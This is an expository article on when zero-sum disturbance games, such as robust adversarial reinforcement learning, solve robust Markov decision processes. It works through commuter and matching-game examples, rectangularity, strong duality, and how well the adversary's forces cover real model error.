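# When a zero-sum disturbance game solves the robust Markov decision process

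## What are a robust Markov decision process and a disturbance game?

A robust Markov decision process is a mathematical model of sequential decisions when nobody knows exactly how the world will respond. It has a set of candidate models of the world instead of just one. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does as well as possible under whichever candidate is worst for it. Engineers face this problem when they train a controller in a simulator and then use it on a real machine, whose friction and mass never quite match the simulator's. A popular way to look for such a policy is a disturbance game, in which the controller trains against a second learner that keeps pushing it off course. The game is often not equivalent to the robust problem, even though the two look alike, and the reasons start with their definitions.

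### Decisions with a known model

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, a reward at each step, and a transition kernel, which specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state.

Consider a commuter who drives to work each morning by the north road or the south road. There are three states: at home, at work on time, and at work late. The choice of road happens at home, and from work the commuter simply drives back. A punctual arrival earns 1 and a late one earns 0. A road crew is blocking one of the roads, so let $p$ be the probability that the north road gets the commuter in on time, and $1-p$ the probability that the south road does. The number $p$ then settles the whole kernel. (Without the cars, this is an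 example from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes.)

The quantity to maximise is the discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ the kernel, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$ and one step per drive, a commuter who is never late collects $0.9+0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots\approx 4.74$.

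A stationary policy depends only on the current state and applies the same rule every time, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Either can be deterministic or randomised. A randomised policy assigns probabilities to the actions, and the action taken is drawn from them. If the commuter knows the kernel, using history or randomisation doesn't help, because some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal. With $p=0.7$, it is optimal to take the north road every day.

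### Decisions with a set of models

Now suppose the commuter does not know $p$. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set, the set of kernels that the policy is evaluated against. In practice it might contain every kernel within some margin of an estimate from data. The inner optimization in the formula finds a fixed policy's worst-case return, which is its lowest return over all kernels in $\mathcal{P}$. The outer optimization finds the policy with the highest worst-case return. That policy is the robust optimum, and its worst-case return is the robust value. Different policies may have different worst kernels.

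Suppose the crew has permanently closed one road and the commuter doesn't know which, so $\mathcal{P}$ contains just two kernels, $p=0$ and $p=1$. Always driving north has a worst-case return of zero. Tossing a coin every morning yields 2.37 under either kernel, half the maximum, and no stationary policy guarantees more. But the commuter can toss the coin on the first morning only, see whether the chosen road was open, and use the open road from then on. This guarantees 4.29, which is the robust value because no policy can guarantee better than even odds of picking the open road on the first morning. Grand-Clément uses the example to prove that solving a robust problem can require memory even with two candidate kernels.

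The trick works because the policy adapts from day to day while the kernel stays fixed. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), calls this static uncertainty. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature (the usual name for whatever picks the kernel) chooses again at every step. If the crew could move its barriers each night, the commuter would learn nothing about today's drive from yesterday's, and the robust value would drop back to 2.37.

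### Adding an opponent

A disturbance game models nature as a player in a zero-sum Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley defined this type of game in 1953 and proved that it has a stationary equilibrium (Solan and Vieille, 2015, *Stochastic games*). Four decades later, Littman introduced it to machine learning in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

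At each step of the game, the agent and the adversary both see the state $s$. The agent picks an action $a$ from its set while the adversary picks $w$ from its own, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a,w)$. The agent receives a reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. The game is an ordinary MDP if the adversary has only one action, and a one-shot game such as rock, paper, scissors if there is only one state. In a disturbance game, $w$ is a disturbance, such as a force, an altered action or a changed parameter.

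Suppose the adversary settles on a stationary strategy $\nu$, which draws $w$ with probability $\nu(w\mid s)$. From the agent's side the game is then just an MDP with the kernel

$$P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_w \nu(w\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,w).$$

The adversary's reachable set is the set of kernels it can produce with its permitted disturbances. How the game compares with the robust problem depends largely on how this set compares with $\mathcal{P}$.

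The agent's expected reward also depends on what each player sees before choosing. Suilen and colleagues give a small example in which, under the same model of the world, nature can hold that reward down to 55 if it sees the agent's action before choosing, but only to 75 if it does not.

Write $J(\pi,\nu)$ for the agent's expected discounted return. The agent's best response to $\nu$ is a policy that maximises $J$ against it, and the adversary's best response to $\pi$ is a strategy that minimises $J$. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. Two further quantities depend on who commits first:

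$$\max_\pi\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)\ \le\ \min_\nu\max_\pi J(\pi,\nu).$$

The left side, the maximin, is the return the agent can guarantee if it commits first and the adversary replies. It has the same max-min form as the robust problem. The right side, the minimax, is the return the agent can get if the adversary commits first. Replying is never worse than committing first, so the left side is never greater than the right. When the two sides are equal (strong duality), the agent's policy in any equilibrium attains the maximin. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) states the equality for games with finitely many states and actions, but the robots trained in these games have continuous states and actions.

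In the example where the crew can move every night, suppose the crew tosses a coin each night and the commuter tosses one each morning. Neither can gain by switching, and the return is 2.37. Always driving north also earns 2.37 against the crew's coin, so it is a best response too. But its worst-case return is zero, because a crew that noticed the habit would block the north road every night. A best response to an adversary's equilibrium strategy is therefore not always robust.

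### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) turned the game into a method for training neural networks, called RARL. They treat an error in the model as an extra force. For example, if a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force at a walking robot's feet, against the direction of motion. They argue that listing every parameter that might differ between the simulator and the world is infeasible, so they train a second network to find the most damaging forces. They hypothesize that a policy robust to all such disturbances will also be robust to changes in the physics.

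They tried it on five simulated bodies:

| Task | What the agent controls | What the adversary controls |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | a one-dimensional force that keeps the pole upright | a two-dimensional force on the pendulum's centre |
| HalfCheetah | six joints | two-dimensional forces on the torso and both feet |
| Swimmer | two joints | a three-dimensional force on the body's centre |
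| Hopper | three joints | a two-dimensional force on the foot |
| Walker2d | six joints | two-dimensional forces on both feet |

The adversary need not have the same powers as the agent. Pinto and colleagues suggest that it could change a friction coefficient during a run, which no robot can do. The designer limits the adversary's strength. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a high enough limit the adversary can always stop the agent from doing the task.

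The two networks start with random weights and train in turns. First, the adversary's weights are frozen while the agent plays batches of episodes against it, and an off-the-shelf optimiser (trust region policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move a policy) raises the agent's return. Then the agent's weights are frozen and the adversary trains in the same way on the reward with its sign flipped. The cycle repeats 100 times for the pendulum and 500 times for the other bodies. When the pendulum's cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the trained adversary pushes it in the direction of travel, so that the pole falls unless the cart speeds up still more. A backward push would only have helped the agent slow down.

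Pinto and colleagues chose this loop because the exact alternative was intractable. Standard methods for Markov games solve a minimax problem at every iteration, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of actions. The loop is still the usual method. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses it with a different optimiser to control small aircraft. *UACER* (2025) adds an ensemble of value estimates and keeps the alternation, but updates the adversary first.

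RARL descends from H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance instead of the average one. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper from 2000 with a journal version in 2005, carried the idea over to learning. In H-infinity control the designer picks a control signal $u$ to keep an error $z$ small while a disturbance $w$ tries to enlarge it:

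$$\min_u\max_w\int_0^\infty\big(z^\top z-\beta^2\,w^\top w\big)\,dt.$$

The second term penalizes large disturbances. If the controller, starting from rest, can keep the integral at or below zero against every $w$, then the energy of the error is at most $\beta^2$ times the energy of the disturbance. The small gain theorem then implies that the controlled system stays stable under any modelling error that behaves like a stable feedback from $z$ to $w$ with gain below $1/\beta$.

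Morimoto and Doya trained an actor that picks $u$, a disturber that picks $w$ and a critic that estimates the value of each state. On a linearised pendulum, the critic's estimates converged to the H-infinity solution, and the actor and disturber came close to theirs. They also trained a controller to swing up a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The controller still succeeded when the mass was raised to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, where a standard learner failed, although the standard learner needed fewer swings under the original conditions. This is a single toy task, but RARL aimed to reproduce the same pattern at scale.

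RARL kept the opponent but replaced the penalty on disturbance size with a hard cap on force. It did not carry over the small gain theorem, so for RARL the link between forces and model error is a hypothesis to test. Other work has stayed closer to the original form. For example, *Taming the Adversary* (2026) bases its training on the ratio of cost to disturbance.

### Three questions to keep apart

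When someone reports that adversarial training made a policy robust, the claim runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether the game poses the right problem depends only on the two formulas, not on training. If the crew has closed one road for good, the robust value is 4.29. If the same situation is modeled as a game in which the crew moves every night, the commuter's equilibrium strategy is to toss a coin each morning, which yields 2.37. A perfect solver of that game would give up about 45 percent of the return that the commuter could have guaranteed. The opposite error, leaving the real world's kernel out of the reachable set, is more dangerous because the guarantee then does not cover the real world. Whether the game poses the right problem depends largely on whether the uncertainty set is convex and whether it is rectangular, meaning that nature can choose the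 kernel at each state independently of the others.

Training may not solve the game. Pinto and colleagues repeat their loop until convergence, but nothing in the loop ensures that it converges, or that it stops at an equilibrium if it does. Each phase finds at best an approximate best response to the current opponent, which can be of little use, as the example of the commuter who always drives north shows. Littman had already warned that two learners using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that assumes a fixed environment, are prone to "locking up" when they train against each other, so that both stop improving too early. *UACER* still lists convergence difficulties among the problems of adversarial training.

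To measure robustness, people usually fix the policy and let an adversary attack it. The policy's return against any particular adversary is at least its return against the worst one, so a weak adversary makes the policy look more robust than it is. The true worst-case return can also be hard to compute. Grand-Clément proves that deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The proof works even when the agent has only one action.

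Littman's experiments show how wide the gap can be. Two Q-learners trained against each other at a simple form of soccer on a four-by-five grid. One of the resulting policies won 99.5 percent of its completed games against a random opponent and 76.3 percent against a hand-built one. Littman then froze that policy and trained a new challenger against it, and the policy won none of roughly 1,200 games. An equilibrium player would have won about half. A policy from minimax-Q, which Littman designed for such games, won 37.5 percent against its own challenger. That challenger was also only a learner, so a better one might have lowered the figure.

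## When is the game's equilibrium the robust optimum?

A disturbance game's equilibrium policy is always a robust optimum for some uncertainty set if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are discounted, and both players move at the same time. The list of disturbances directly determines this set, which is always convex and rectangular. The proof needs both properties. In practice, the designer needs to check whether this is the set they wanted to guard against.

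### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Think of a kernel as a table with one row for each state-action pair, where the row for $(s,a)$ lists the probabilities of the next states. The rows that belong to one state $s$, one row per action, form a block $P_s$. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets of blocks,

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_s,$$

so that the adversary's choice of block at one state puts no limit on its choice at any other. The set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets of rows, $\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. In that case the adversary can also choose the row for one action without affecting the rows for the other actions at the same state. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is s-rectangular.

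The set is s-rectangular if, whenever we copy the blocks for some of the states from one kernel in the set and the remaining blocks from another, the resulting kernel is also in the set.

Suilen and colleagues give an example with three unknown probabilities: $x$ and $y$, which belong to two actions at the same state, and $z$, which belongs to another state. If each can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. If $y$ must equal $2x$, the set is only s-rectangular, because the constraint ties two actions together but stays within one state. If $z$ must also equal $x$, the set isn't rectangular at all.

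The commuter's uncertainty set is s-rectangular because the two roads linked by the unknown $p$ both start from home. It is not (s,a)-rectangular, since an (s,a)-rectangular set would let the crew block both roads on the same morning. An unknown mass or friction coefficient usually rules out both kinds of rectangularity, because the same number affects the robot's motion in every state.

Grand-Clément writes that Satia and Lave used (s,a)-rectangular sets in the first paper on robust MDPs, in 1973. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the modern version in 2005. Wiesemann and co-authors introduced the name "s-rectangular" in 2013.

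### Two ways to build the game

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the robust problem becomes a game in which the players take turns:

1. At state $s$ the agent picks an action $a$. It receives no reward yet, and the game moves to an intermediate state labelled $(s,a)$.
2. The adversary now knows both the state and the action, and it picks a row from $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$.
3. The agent receives the expected reward under that row, and the row's probabilities determine the next ordinary state.

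One step of the original problem takes two steps in this game, so the discount factor per game step is $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The rewards arrive one game step late, and dividing them by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ corrects for that.

For an s-rectangular set, the players have to move at the same time:

1. At state $s$ the agent draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$. Meanwhile the adversary picks a whole block from $\mathcal{P}_s$, with a row for every action, and doesn't see which action the agent has drawn.
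2. The row for $a$ determines the reward and the odds of each next state. The discount factor is $\gamma$, as in the original problem.

Shapley studied simultaneous games. Iyengar, as well as Nilim and El Ghaoui, linked (s,a)-rectangular problems to turn-based games, which game theorists call games of perfect information.

In the robust problem, the adversary picks one kernel at the start and keeps it. In both games, it may randomise, and it may base each choice on everything that has happened so far, including its own earlier choices. For the sets in the theorem below, neither of these freedoms changes the value.

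### The uncertainty set behind a disturbance game

In a disturbance game the adversary doesn't pick rows or blocks directly. It picks a disturbance $w$ from some set $W$, and the simulator turns $w$ into transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a,w)$. Suppose the players move simultaneously and the disturbance affects the reward only through the next state. A stationary strategy $\nu$ then produces the kernel $P_\nu$, which at each state is an average of the disturbed blocks, with weights $\nu(w\mid s)$. The adversary can use any weights, and its weights at one state don't restrict its weights at another. Its reachable set is therefore

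$$\mathcal{P}_W=\prod_s \operatorname{conv}\{P(\cdot\mid s,\cdot,w): w\in W\},$$

where $\operatorname{conv}$ denotes the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages. This is the set whose robust problem the game solves. It is convex and s-rectangular whatever the disturbances are. It is also compact (closed and bounded, so that a worst kernel exists) if $W$ is finite, or if $W$ is compact and the probabilities vary continuously with $w$.

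If the adversary sees the action before it picks $w$, its weights can depend on the action too. The reachable set becomes

$$\prod_{s,a}\operatorname{conv}\{P(\cdot\mid s,a,w): w\in W\},$$

which contains $\mathcal{P}_W$ and is often much larger, so the agent's equilibrium return is the same or lower. Take a road crew with two disturbances, "block the north road" and "block the south road". If the crew has to choose before the commuter leaves, the commuter's equilibrium return is 2.37, as before. If the crew can watch which way the car turns, the commuter is late every day and the return is zero. The simulator and the list of disturbances are identical in the two cases. A designer who feeds the agent's current action to the adversary's network has therefore changed the robust problem, perhaps without meaning to.

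### The theorem

Grand-Clément proves that, with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, the maximin of the return equals its minimax if $\mathcal{P}$ is compact, convex and s-rectangular. Here the agent chooses among stationary policies (possibly randomised) and the adversary chooses among the kernels in $\mathcal{P}$. Grand-Clément also proves that, under the same conditions, a single stationary policy is optimal for every starting state and no history-dependent policy has a higher worst-case return.

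This equality is strong duality, and it is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium. To see one direction, suppose $(\pi^*,P^*)$ is an equilibrium. Then

$$\max_\pi\min_P R(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \min_P R(\pi^*,P)=R(\pi^*,P^*)=\max_\pi R(\pi,P^*)\ \ge\ \min_P\max_\pi R(\pi,P).$$

The two equalities hold because each strategy is a best response to the other. But the left end can never exceed the right end, since committing first is never an advantage. So all the terms in the chain are equal, which means $\pi^*$ attains the maximin and is the robust optimum.

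Conversely, if strong duality holds, any robust optimum forms an equilibrium with any kernel that attains the minimax. A solver can therefore return any equilibrium, because the agent's policy in each one is a robust optimum. The agent's policy from one equilibrium and the adversary's kernel from another also form an equilibrium.

### How the proof works

In general, the return does not meet the conditions for applying the best-known minimax theorems directly. Von Neumann's theorem covers functions that are linear in each player's choice. Sion's requires only that the function be quasi-concave in the maximiser's choice and quasi-convex in the minimiser's (weak forms of having a single peak and a single valley). Because the policy and the kernel act again at every step, the return involves products of their entries of every length, and it can curve in either direction.

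A single step is much simpler. Let $v(s)$ be some guess at the value of each state, and define

$$(T^{\pi,P}v)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

This is the one-step Bellman expression: the expected reward now plus the discounted guess for the state that comes next. With $v$ held fixed it is bilinear, meaning linear in the agent's action probabilities and linear in the adversary's block. Both players choose from compact convex sets, so Sion's theorem applies and the order of commitment doesn't matter at any single state:

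$$\max_\pi\min_P\,(T^{\pi,P}v)(s)=\min_P\max_\pi\,(T^{\pi,P}v)(s).$$

What remains is to get from one step to the whole return. Grand-Clément does it by rewriting the return as a small optimization problem. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of the starting state. Then

$$R(\pi,P)=\min\Big\{\sum_s p_0(s)v(s)\ :\ v(s)\ge (T^{\pi,P}v)(s)\ \text{for all } s\Big\}.$$

The true values satisfy the constraints with equality. Any other $v$ that satisfies them is at least as high everywhere, because applying $T^{\pi,P}$ to it over and over can only lower it, and the results converge to the true values. The rest of the argument changes the constraints one player at a time:

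1. Minimise over kernels. The constraint at $s$ involves only the block $P_s$, and s-rectangularity lets the adversary pick each block separately. The constraints therefore become $v(s)\ge\min_P(T^{\pi,P}v)(s)$.
2. Maximise over policies. The agent can also choose its action probabilities separately at each state, so the constraints become $v(s)\ge\max_\pi\min_P(T^{\pi,P}v)(s)$. The problem now computes the maximin.
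3. Swap the max and the min inside each constraint, by Sion's theorem.
4. Undo the first two steps with the adversary now on the outside. The result is the minimax.

Only the swap uses convexity. Rectangularity allows the adversary's choice to be moved into and out of the constraints. Without it, the worst blocks at two states might come from different kernels, with no single kernel in the set that has both blocks.

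The agent must also be able to choose its action probabilities in each state independently. A table of action probabilities allows this, but a neural network shares its weights across states, so changing the probabilities in one state usually changes them in others. The theorem therefore does not guarantee an equilibrium among the policies that a particular network can represent.

Memory doesn't help the agent. Once the kernel is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, where some stationary policy is optimal, so the minimax is the same whether or not the agent has memory. A history-dependent policy can't guarantee more than the minimax, and by strong duality a stationary policy already guarantees that much.

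Grand-Clément gives a second proof, modelled on the classic proof that finite games have Nash equilibria. It maps each pair $(\pi,P)$ to a set of replies, which pair the stationary policies that are optimal against $P$ from every starting state with the kernels that are worst for $\pi$ from every starting state. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields a pair that is among its own replies, and that pair is an equilibrium. The replies must be optimal from every starting state because the theorem needs each set of replies to be convex, and the policies that are optimal for one particular starting distribution may not form a convex set. The one-step argument also gives a way to compute an equilibrium, which is to start with any $v$ and repeatedly replace each $v(s)$ by the value of the one-step game at $s$. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, but it also requires solving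 a minimax problem, which Pinto and colleagues wanted to avoid when they trained two networks in turns.

### The matching game

A game with one decision state gives a numerical example of all this. The agent has two actions. Action 1 succeeds with probability $p$ and gives a reward of 1, and action 2 succeeds with probability $1-p$ and gives a reward of 2. Success ends the game. After a failure the agent tries again, with a discount factor of 1/2. The adversary tries to make the agent's chosen action fail, and its disturbances are "make action 1 fail" ($p=0$) and "make action 2 fail" ($p=1$). It can produce any $p$ between 0 and 1 by randomising, so the reachable set is convex. The set is also s-rectangular, because only one state has any uncertainty.

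Let $x$ be the probability that the agent picks action 1. The agent's return $v$ satisfies

$$v=xp+2(1-x)(1-p)+\tfrac12\big(1-xp-(1-x)(1-p)\big)v,$$

where the last term is the chance of failure times the discounted value of trying again. Solving for $v$ gives

$$v(x,p)=\frac{2\,\big(xp+2(1-x)(1-p)\big)}{1+xp+(1-x)(1-p)}.$$

Even this tiny game is not linear. If the agent always plays action 1, the return is $2p/(1+p)$, which is concave in $p$ where von Neumann's theorem would need it to be linear. (A ratio of linear functions does satisfy Sion's weaker conditions, so a direct proof would work here. It would not work for games with more states.)

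To find the robust optimum, fix $x$ and look for the worst $p$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant, so the worst $p$ is at one end:

$$v(x,0)=\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x},\qquad v(x,1)=\frac{2x}{1+x}.$$

The first expression falls as $x$ grows and the second rises, so the smaller of the two is highest where they meet. Setting them equal gives $x^2+2x-2=0$, whose positive root is $x^*=\sqrt3-1\approx0.732$. The worst-case return there is $2-2/\sqrt3\approx0.845$.

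If the adversary commits first, the agent knows $p$ and gets $2p/(1+p)$ by always playing action 1 or $4(1-p)/(2-p)$ by always playing action 2. Mixing never beats the better of the two. The adversary minimizes the larger of these returns by making them equal, which leads to the same quadratic equation. So $p^*$ is also $\sqrt3-1$, and the return is again 0.845. The maximin and the minimax are equal, as the theorem guarantees.

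At $p^*$ the agent gets 0.845 whatever it does. Its policies differ only in how they do against other values of $p$:

| Agent's policy | Return against $p^*$ | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0.845 | 0 (at $p=0$) |
| Always action 2 | 0.845 | 0 (at $p=1$) |
| Each action half the time | 0.845 | 0.667 (at $p=1$) |
| Action 1 with probability 0.732 | 0.845 | 0.845 (at every $p$) |

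All four policies are best responses to the adversary's equilibrium strategy, but only the last is a robust optimum. Always playing action 1 fails for the same reason as always driving north did. The theorem applies to pairs of mutual best responses, and $p^*$ is not a best response to "always action 1". The players also don't reach the equilibrium by best-responding in turns, because against any $p$ other than 0.732 the agent's only best response is to always play the same action.

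The step-by-step method does converge to the exact value. Starting from $v=0$, the one-step game has payoffs of 1 and 2 for success and nothing for failure, and its value is 0.667. In the next round a failure is worth half of 0.667, and the value rises to 0.810. The next two rounds give 0.838 and 0.844. The exact value is irrational, so a numerical solver can only approximate it. Grand-Clément uses the example to show that a game described with simple numbers can have an irrational value.

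### What happens without convexity

The original commuter problem, with one road permanently closed, has an s-rectangular set with two kernels, $p=0$ and $p=1$. The set isn't convex, and strong duality fails. The best stationary policy guarantees 2.37, but if the crew commits first, the commuter can look up which road is open and get 4.74. The robust value is 4.29, and the commuter needs memory to get it.

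A disturbance game cannot represent this set, because an adversary that may toss a coin each night can also produce $p=1/2$. The game instead correctly solves the problem for the convex hull of the two kernels. This doesn't change the worst-case return of a stationary policy, which is the same over an s-rectangular set as over its convex hull, but the commuter loses the chance to learn from earlier drives.

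(s,a)-rectangular sets don't need convexity at all. Given the values $v$, the adversary can go through the actions one by one and pick the worst row for each:

$$\tilde P(\cdot\mid s,a)\in\arg\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}q(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

The adversary's choice of rows doesn't depend on how often the agent uses each action, so the adversary loses nothing by choosing first. The maximin and the minimax therefore coincide, and showing this doesn't require Sion's theorem. The agent doesn't need to randomise and can simply take the action whose worst row is best.

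In the matching game, the adversary cannot do this. Making action 1 fail makes action 2 succeed, so the adversary's best choice depends on what the agent is likely to play, and the agent gains by randomising. Grand-Clément proves that the agent never needs to mix more than $d+1$ actions at a state, where $d$ is the dimension of the set of blocks $\mathcal{P}_s$. A simultaneous game with $k$ disturbances has $d\le k-1$, so mixing at most $k$ actions is enough.

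### Why randomising and memory don't help the adversary

Suppose the adversary draws a fresh block at every step from some probability distribution, and the agent doesn't see the draw before acting. The chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ is then the average of $P(s'\mid s,a)$ over the draws. The agent's history of states and actions therefore has the same distribution as if the adversary had used the mean kernel at every step. If the uncertainty set is convex, it contains the mean kernel, so the adversary could have chosen that kernel without randomizing.

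This works only if the adversary draws a new disturbance at every step. If the crew tosses a coin once and closes the losing road for good, the mean kernel is still $p=1/2$, but the commuter can find the open road on the first morning and collect 4.29 instead of 2.37. Drawing one disturbance at the start of an episode and keeping it therefore makes a different game.

Memory doesn't help the adversary, for much the same reason that it doesn't help the agent. If the agent plays a stationary policy and the set is s-rectangular, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions at $s$ are the blocks in $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is the negative of the agent's, so it has a stationary deterministic solution. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, state that for compact, convex, s-rectangular sets, the robust value is therefore the same whether the adversary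 must keep one kernel forever or may choose a new one at every step based on the whole history. They trace the result back to Shapley's 1953 paper. For sets that aren't rectangular, the difference between the two values can be large.

Computing a fixed policy's worst-case return is NP-hard in general, but for an s-rectangular set it is as easy as solving the adversary's MDP, provided that finding the worst block at a single state is easy.

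### Average return

All of this relies on discounting, which limits how much the distant future can matter. Some designers prefer the long-run average reward per step, because their problem has no natural discount factor. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the two kinds of rectangular set then behave very differently:

| Uncertainty set | Discounted return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular, compact | some stationary deterministic policy is optimal | the same, but a worst kernel may not exist |
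| s-rectangular, compact, convex | some stationary policy is optimal, but it may have to randomise | an optimal policy may not exist, and if one does, it may need memory |

So a turn-based game keeps most of its guarantees, unlike a simultaneous one. Mertens and Neyman proved that simultaneous games with finitely many states and actions have a value under average return, but Grand-Clément concludes that this result doesn't carry over directly to the robust problem. The strategies in the theorem can depend on the opponent's past moves, and an adversary that has to stick to one kernel cannot react to those moves.

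### Is rectangularity necessary?

Rectangularity is a strong assumption, so it is worth asking whether a weaker one would do. Consider a one-shot decision with two possible starting states, A and B, that share an unknown $p$ between 0 and 1. In A, the agent's better action pays $1-p$ on average, and its other action always loses 1. In B, the agent can abstain and get nothing, or it can bet and get $2p-1$ on average. (This is a simplified telling of an example from Grand-Clément.)

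If the agent knows that it will start in B, it should abstain, because $p$ might be 0. But suppose that a fair coin decides the starting state. If the agent plans to abstain in B, its return is $(1-p)/2$, which is zero at $p=1$. If it plans to bet half the time in B, its return is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every $p$. The bet in B is a hedge against a high $p$ in A. No single policy is optimal for both ways of starting, and a calculation that treats the states separately can't find the hedge, because it assumes $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B at the same time. A disturbance game whose adversary picks $p$ afresh at each state makes the same assumption. Its equilibrium policy abstains in B, and in the real problem that policy guarantees nothing.

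Grand-Clément shows that if a compact convex uncertainty set with at least two states and two actions is not s-rectangular, then for some reward function and discount factor, no single policy is optimal for all starting distributions. He also shows that the state-by-state Bellman calculation gives the right robust value over the convex hull of a compact set, for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions, only if that convex hull is s-rectangular. Similar results hold for (s,a)-rectangular sets, with deterministic policies.

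In this sense, rectangularity is the weakest sufficient assumption if the result must hold for every reward function. A non-rectangular set may still work for a particular reward function. Grand-Clément notes that several such sets keep their good properties if the reward depends only on the current state and action, not on the next state.

An equilibrium can exist without rectangularity. In the example with A and B there is only one decision, so the return is linear in each player's choice, and strong duality holds even though both states share $p$. In equilibrium, the adversary chooses $p=1/2$ and the agent bets half the time in B. Finding this equilibrium requires a game in which the adversary picks a single $p$ for both states. The usual disturbance game doesn't have that constraint, because the adversary makes a new choice at every state.

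## What if the disturbances do not match the real model error?

A disturbance game solves the robust problem for the kernels that its adversary can reach. If the real machine's kernel lies outside that set, the policy has no guarantee on that machine. If the set includes the real kernel but also many that no real machine has, the policy gives up return to guard against them.

### The coverage rule

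Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of kernels that the real machine might have, and fix a policy $\pi$. A disturbance strategy $\nu$ imitates a kernel $P$ if $\pi$ earns the same expected return under both, so that $J(\pi,\nu)=R(\pi,P)$. This holds if the disturbed simulator produces every sequence of states and actions with the same probability as the real machine and gives the same rewards.

Suppose that for every $P$ in $\mathcal{P}$ the adversary has an imitating strategy $\nu_P$. Then

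$$\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)\ \le\ J(\pi,\nu_P)\ =\ R(\pi,P).$$

This holds for every $P$, including the worst one, so

$$\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)\ \le\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P).$$

The policy's worst case in the game is therefore a lower bound on its worst case on the real machine. If the adversary can imitate every $P$ against every policy, we can maximise both sides of this bound over $\pi$, so the game's maximin is at most the robust value. The argument uses only the fact that adding options can't raise a minimum, so it doesn't need convexity, rectangularity or an equilibrium.

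The argument fails if even one kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ has no imitator. In the commuter example, suppose the designer lets the road crew vary $p$, the chance that the north road is open, only between 0.6 and 0.8. The equilibrium policy is to drive north every day, which guarantees a return of $0.6\times4.74\approx2.84$. If the north road is in fact closed for good, this policy earns zero, the lowest possible return, while tossing a coin every morning to choose a road would have earned 2.37.

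A small mismatch can be harmless. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state and action. If each row of the real kernel differs from the same row of some reachable kernel by at most $\varepsilon$, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability, the two returns differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ that is $90\varepsilon$, while the highest possible return is 10. This bound rarely helps with robots, though. In a deterministic simulator, a slightly heavier robot ends each step in a slightly different state, so the two rows don't overlap and $\varepsilon$ is 2, its largest possible value.

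### Imitating a wrong mass

RARL rests on the idea that a modelling error acts like an extra force. For a wrong mass we can work out what that force has to be. Let a body move along a line while the agent pushes it with force $u$. The simulated body has mass $m_0$ and the real one has mass $m$. The real acceleration is $u/m$, and the simulated acceleration with an extra force $w$ is $(u+w)/m_0$. The two are equal exactly when

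$$w=\Big(\frac{m_0}{m}-1\Big)u.$$

If the real body is twice as heavy as the modeled one, $w=-u/2$, so the adversary has to cancel half of the agent's action. If the real body is half as heavy, $w=u$. Gravity gives both bodies the same acceleration, so it does not affect $w$.

The imitating force thus depends on the agent's action. A constant backward push would not work, because it would keep slowing the body down after the agent stops pushing, when a heavy body would coast.

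The adversary can produce such a force if the agent's policy is deterministic, because the action is then a function of the state and the adversary can learn that function. But in RARL both players see only the state before they move, and the policies that Pinto and colleagues train are random. Suppose the agent pushes with $+1$ or $-1$ on a coin toss. To imitate a doubled mass, the total force must be $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, which has a variance of $\tfrac14$. A force that the adversary picks without seeing the toss is independent of it, so the total force has a variance of at least 1 and cannot imitate the heavier body. Showing the action to the adversary solves this, but it also gives the adversary the larger, (s,a)-rectangular reachable set.

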